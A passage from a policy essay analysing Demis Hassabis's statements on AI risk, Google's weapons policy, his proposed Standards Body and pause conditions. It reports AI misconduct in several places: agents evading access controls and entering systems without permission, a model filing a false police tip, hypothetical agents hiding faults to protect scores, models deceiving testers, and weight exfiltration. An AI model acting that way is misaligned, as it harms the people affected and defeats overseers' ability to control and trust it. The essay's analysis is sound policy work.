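A better reason to work on both risks at once is that a defence against misuse can fail because of poor control. Hassabis touched on this a minute later, when he suggested using AI to give early warning of biological or nuclear misuse, but added that this would help only if the AI was itself reliable. He called it an "interlocking problem".

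Better control can also make misuse worse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants can help a user who wants to kill people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an AGI aligned with human goals creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and recommend good governance along with technical safeguards. Hassabis's two remedies can therefore conflict, which he did not mention to Fridman. One possible solution is to make the model follow its developer's rules even when the user objects, but preventing misuse would then depend heavily on the developer.

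### What the pair leaves out

Shah and colleagues divide the dangers into four areas. The table illustrates each with the same event, a citywide power cut. The hacker and overloaded line cases are adapted from their examples, and the other two are invented.

| Area | What goes wrong | How the lights go out |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to do harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses a model to break into the grid's control software |
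| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend | An agent hides a growing fault because reporting it would lower its performance score |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing that it will | An agent overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, companies and systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | Competing utilities cut staff to match each other's costs until nobody can run the grid by hand |

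"Knowingly" is a broad technical term here. It means that the cause of the harm lies in the model or its training, where researchers could in principle find it. The areas also overlap, since a misaligned system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the laboratory.

Misuse is the same in both schemes, and misalignment is roughly what Hassabis calls loss of control. His company's safety plan covers only these two risks. The paper leaves mistakes out of scope because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already works well against them. It also excludes structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions that one developer cannot create.

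Those are good reasons to limit a technical plan, but weaker reasons to leave structural risks out of a public answer about what could go wrong. The researchers' own examples include a gradual transfer of political and economic power to AI systems. People could lose control of society this way even with no hacker involved and no AI system acting against its instructions.

Hassabis does talk about some of this, but usually as a separate subject. He told CNN he was not too worried about mass unemployment, because new and often better jobs usually replace the old ones, but added, "We'll see if that happens this time". He also thought society would need a way to distribute the extra wealth. He told Axios he was surprised that economists and philosophers were not spending more time on what the world should look like after AGI, even if everything went right. He called for international cooperation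 in all three interviews, but by February 2026 he had reduced this to "maybe at least minimum standards".

In New Delhi he went further and said that the societal challenges might be harder than the technical ones, according to Metro Vaartha. If they are, his two main risks leave out much of the hardest part of the problem.

### When the user is a government

The phrase "bad actors" suggests criminals, terrorists and hostile regimes, but elected governments and AI companies can also use AI to hurt people. Whether that counts as misuse depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's intent. Under this definition, if a developer sells a model to an army for choosing targets, the army's use of it for that purpose is not misuse, regardless of who is killed.

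In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project for identifying targets, Google promised not to pursue certain applications of AI. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, these included weapons, anything else designed mainly to injure people or to help others do so, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) confirms.

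Hassabis and Manyika gave Google's reasons in the same blog post that announced the new work on loss of control. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that there was a global competition to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security". They said Google would respect international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweighed the risks. They did not mention weapons or say that Google had removed its old promises.

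The argument has some force, because democracies' refusal to build military AI may make the world more dangerous if authoritarian states build it. Some government work, such as defending the water system, also helps carry out Hassabis's own remedies. But this is a case for defensive work, which Google could have allowed while keeping the ban on weapons. Instead, it replaced a rule that outsiders could check with its own judgement.

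A columnist in Business Standard found it troubling that Hassabis, of all people, had put his name to the change. In 2018, as a former Google DeepMind employee recalls in Transformer, he joined more than 2,400 people in AI in pledging to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Signing the blog post did not break that pledge, which covers only weapons that kill without human control. But Hassabis did help remove Google's broader rule on weapons in general, which had made his own pledge easy to keep.

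He has since become more comfortable with military customers. In January 2026 he told staff that Google DeepMind was "leaning more" into defence and national security contracts, according to Claw Times's summary of a Business Insider report based on a recording of the meeting. Yet when Fridman asked in July 2025 whether states might escalate towards AI weapons in something like a new Manhattan Project, Hassabis said he hoped not. He thought it would be very dangerous and not the right use of the technology.

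## From warning to proposal in 2026

Hassabis's optimism about AI has always depended on people having enough time, and during 2026 his estimate of that time shrank. At Davos in January, he said his timeline was roughly the same as a year earlier and, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, put AGI five to ten years away. By October he expected it within two to three years.

| Occasion in 2026 | Forecast | Years this implies |
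|---|---|---|
| Davos, January | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| New Delhi, February | Possibly within five years | By early 2031 |
| Stanford talk, published in June | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| Essay, July | "Only a few short years away" | Not specific |
| October | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The early end of Hassabis's range for AGI moved by about two years and the late end by six or seven, so most of the change came from him dropping the slower possibilities, which had left time to set up new institutions. Governments took almost three years to get from his 2023 suggestion of an IPCC for AI to a UN panel's preliminary report. At that speed, a body they started planning in October 2026 would publish its first findings around when he expects AGI.

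Hassabis told his Stanford audience that agents had become useful in people's work that year, and that several technologies he had thought further off were coming together. He said society needed to hear this because it did not have long to prepare.

### Why the laboratories race

At Davos, Hassabis worried that researchers would split into rival projects and race each other instead of working together on safety, which would then be much harder to ensure.

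He explained the mechanism in the Stanford talk, which McDowell (2026) published. He said that no laboratory leader wants a catastrophe, but that they are all caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. Suppose two laboratories each have a new model and could spend three more months testing it. If both do, neither loses ground, but if only one does, it loses customers and the public still gets the other's less-tested model. Each laboratory therefore gains by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. Hassabis called the result a "race to the bottom" and said that the rivalry between the United States and China added a second race to the commercial one.

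The comparison is imperfect because in a true prisoners' dilemma, a laboratory would release early even if it knew its rival would wait. Hassabis and Amodei both suggested at Davos that they would like to go more slowly if others did too. If they meant it, they mainly lack a way to check that everyone else is waiting, which is an easier problem to solve. A voluntary scheme could work among laboratories willing to wait for each other, but it would fail if they cheated whenever it benefited them.

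Hassabis said that, if he could have chosen, the best researchers would have built AGI together in something like CERN. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime they could have used specialised systems such as AlphaFold to work on diseases. That hope ended when chatbots turned general-purpose AI into a product that companies could improve with engineering and money. One of the main arguments against delaying AGI is that people will die of diseases it would have cured. His alternative weakens that argument, because fewer people would die from a delay if specialised systems can find many of those cures.

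### The July essay

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, Hassabis turned these worries into a plan, though he did not mention extinction. He wrote that frontier models already cause problems for cybersecurity, and that nuclear and biological threats may soon follow. Later, he wrote, people will need safeguards to keep control of agentic systems that improve themselves, and will have to deal with dangers nobody has identified yet.

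He gave a more specific timeline in an interview the same day. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities and pose far worse biological and nuclear threats. That would be by about January 2028, which fits his 2024 forecast that openness would become dangerous in two to four years. He added that the big laboratories' own future models would be dangerous too.

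His central claim was that progress at the frontier is "outpacing our understanding of the technology". At Stanford he had said that leading scientists would not even agree on a short list of the checks AI needs. This lack of understanding is a good reason to slow down, but it is also a problem for a plan based on testing, because testers have to know what to look for. A test can show that a model can help build a weapon, but it is much harder to show that a model won't deceive people, since a deceptive model might behave well during the test.

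### How the Standards Body would work

Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices Wall Street firms. The industry funds FINRA, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. AI companies would probably pay most of the new body's costs, which would be high because it would need excellent researchers and a lot of computing power. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security tests.

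The Standards Body would first choose benchmarks and set threshold scores on them. Any model that met the thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer had released the weights. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they would become compulsory, and a developer could deploy a frontier model in the US market only if it passed. Less capable models, for example from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

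Developers would help design the first tests, which the body would update perhaps every quarter. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise tune their models to pass.

The exemption has a weakness because Hassabis wanted the body to update the thresholds as AI improves. If the body raises them each time, a model that counts as frontier-class in 2026 may be exempt in 2028, even though it will be just as good at helping someone make a pathogen. Hassabis was worried about this kind of model when he talked to Axios about open source. The body could solve the problem by keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities, regardless of what the best models can do.

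Most of the plan's provisions help more with one of Hassabis's two risks than with the other:

| Provision | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking and biological abilities | Show what a criminal could do with the model | Show how much damage the model could do by itself |
| Tests for deception and for bypassing guardrails | Little | Look directly for the warning signs |
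| Reasoning in words that people can read | Little | Helps people notice bad intentions before the model acts |
| Watermarks on AI-generated images | Make fakes easier to spot | None |
| Internal cybersecurity and staff vetting | Make it harder to steal a model | Little, unless they also restrict the model itself |
| Review before release | Keeps a dangerous model from the public | Comes after the developer has started using the model |
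| Coordinated slowdown | Gives defenders time to repair software | Gives researchers time to work on control |

The plan is stronger against misuse than against loss of control. A criminal usually has to wait until a developer releases a model, so a check just before release comes early enough. A model can escape its developer's control earlier, while engineers are still testing it or using it to write code for its successor. The compulsory stage covers only deployment in the US market, so a developer could run an untested model inside its own data centres for a year without breaking the rule.

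### From rejecting a pause to planning for one

Hassabis had refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and told Mallaby that a pause would be useful only if it bound the whole world. In January 2026 he sounded more favourable to slowing down. Shortages of components such as memory chips were holding back AI progress, and he said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". At Davos the following week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to join, and he answered, "I think so."

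Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* confirms the answer. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces a longer version from the journalist Robert Wright, including the condition that Hassabis attached: it would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. Wright pointed out that this made it an easy thing to say, because nobody expected the other companies to agree. (The Forum's transcript of a different Davos session also has Hassabis saying "I would prefer that" about AGI taking longer. Transformer attributes the words to Amodei.)

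In 2026 Hassabis still held that a pause would need worldwide agreement, but he said he would support one on that condition. In 2023 he had cited the same requirement to explain why a pause would fail.

In the July essay, Hassabis went further by giving the Standards Body a role. If the situation became serious enough, he wrote, it could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He did not say what would trigger this, who would decide or what would happen to a laboratory that carried on. The body's only real penalty would be to keep a model out of the US market, which would not stop anyone from training one. To enforce a slowdown, it would probably need to monitor large data centres, which the essay does not discuss. The clause is still a real change for Hassabis, who had regarded a pause as unworkable, but it is closer to a statement of intent than to a mechanism.

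### Reception

Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and rival laboratories before he published the plan. He told Axios that he was hearing "very positive" things from the administration and that the leaders of the other major laboratories agreed at a high level. Both claims are his own accounts of private conversations.

The companies had a recent reason to want clear rules. In June, the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A predictable 30-day review is much better for a developer than an unpredictable ban, so industry support does not prove that the plan is strict.

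Amodei wanted a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft, with the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's plan would also eventually block models, but only after a voluntary period of unspecified length, and an organisation funded largely by the companies would run the tests. Amodei's plan is safer if the companies cannot be trusted to fund the organisation that tests their models. Hassabis's might start sooner and adapt faster, which matters if AGI is only a few years away.

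Analysts and technology executives outside the laboratories were divided, according to comments collected by 葉 (2026) in *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術*. An analyst at the research firm Gartner thought self-regulation could not work because companies have to put shareholders first. The chief strategy officer of Tribeca Softtech expected the standards to reflect the interests of the member companies, whose views tend to dominate working groups, but still preferred having imperfect standards soon to waiting for perfect ones.

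Hassabis told Axios that a majority of the board would be independent, with Turing Award winners among its members. But in the essay he promised only that the board would include independent experts, and two seats out of fifteen would satisfy that. A government that adopts the plan should require an independent majority in the rules.

The chief analyst at Greyhound Research warned that other countries may distrust tests that the US government leads and that focus on national security. The European Union, Britain and China already have their own arrangements. China also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, to be based in Shanghai, a year before Hassabis published his essay. Hassabis hoped that the American body would lead to shared international standards, but Chinese developers have little reason to hand their best models to US national laboratories. Without those developers, the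 plan could ease the race between companies but not the one between countries.

The most useful suggestion came from a supporter, the chief information officer of Acceligence, who argued that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was a better precedent than FINRA. The American nuclear industry set up the institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it sends industry experts to review the safety of each other's plants. Operators had a selfish reason to take the reviews seriously, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies may be in a similar position, though they have not yet had a comparable accident.

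### Warning shots

On August 5, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Google Reshuffles AI Leadership as Jeff Dean Leaves* (Jungco, 2026) described this as a move into a research role. The change probably leaves him freer to talk about the dangers of the AI race but less able to slow Google's part in it.

Hassabis spoke at an AI summit in Dublin on October 14, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026), he called these "early warning shots". He said the incidents had been minor because the AI systems were not very powerful yet, but that future ones could be major in the next year or two unless companies and governments did more to secure AI.

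刘 (2026) describes several of the incidents in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had got past the controls on their internet access and entered parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations without permission during tests. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model it had told to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

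In July, Hassabis had used the phrase "warning shots" for AI-driven cyber risks in general. In Dublin he applied it to agents that had exceeded their limits without a criminal directing them. The incidents are therefore much better evidence for loss of control than anything he could cite in 2025. They are weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, since many of them happened in security tests, where developers ask models to hack. His explanation for the limited damage is also incomplete. The police website's spam filter stopped the false murder tip, which had nothing to do with how powerful the model was. For now, ordinary defences work against some of these failures.

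Hassabis's Dublin warning has an approximate deadline, unlike his statement that p(doom) is "non-zero". If security has not improved much by the end of 2028 and agents have caused no major incident, he will have been wrong.

He also called for certification that is "proportionate with the risks" and can change quickly, and for safety practices from biology and the nuclear industry. But he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar limits, according to InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. In 2023 he had signed the CAIS statement to lend the subject credibility. By late 2026 the subject was already credible, and he had his own plan to promote.

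His next intervention was in support of a government. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

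- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain plans to seek an agreement on these, the "Manchester Compact", when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

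Hassabis reposted the statement within hours, when it was already December 1 in Beijing. 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) reports that he called human oversight and adaptable safety standards essential, and looked forward to working with governments to balance AI's potential and risks. The endorsement did not commit Google to anything, and it was unsurprising because Burnham had consulted both him and Amodei two days earlier.

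Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the Standards Body to be working "before year-end". Three months later in Dublin, he still described certification as something to build up and an international body as a future need. Reports of his reaction to Burnham do not mention a working American body either. He allowed "months" for a task that involves Congress or the White House, several competing companies and a new testing organisation, so a delay would not be surprising. If the relatively modest, voluntary first stage takes much longer than he planned, the compulsory stage may not be ready before AGI arrives.

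### Building what he warns about

Critics can reasonably object that Hassabis was contributing to the race he warned about. At Davos he said that Google DeepMind had regained the intensity of a start-up and was getting used to "shipping our models more and more quickly". He also spoke of the self-improvement loop "that we're all working on", minutes before saying that a slightly slower pace might be good. Six months later, he listed self-improving systems among the dangers in his essay.

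In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, calling it experimental, weeks before it published the model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. The company said it was honouring its commitments. In July 2026, Hassabis named publishing detailed model cards as one of the practices the Standards Body should encourage.

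Hassabis gave his main defence in the Bloomberg interview, where he said that a pause needs international collaboration and that it would be "no use" for one company, one country or even the whole West to stop alone. This is largely true of a complete stop. If Google DeepMind had closed in January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories would have carried on, and Hassabis would have lost most of his influence over them.

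But the defence applies only to a complete stop. A company can publish its safety documents on time without waiting for anyone else, and the burden is small. Some slowdowns would not need worldwide cooperation either. Amodei argued at Davos that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining race would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. He may be too optimistic, since he leaves out OpenAI and others, but his argument suggests that a few American companies could gain some time by themselves.

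Hassabis could also make his conditional support for a pause more concrete by having Google publicly promise to slow its largest training runs if named competitors did the same and allowed inspections. Google would lose nothing if they refused, and their agreement would give him the extra time he says the work requires. At the end of the Davos session, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him and Amodei that they "could do something about that".
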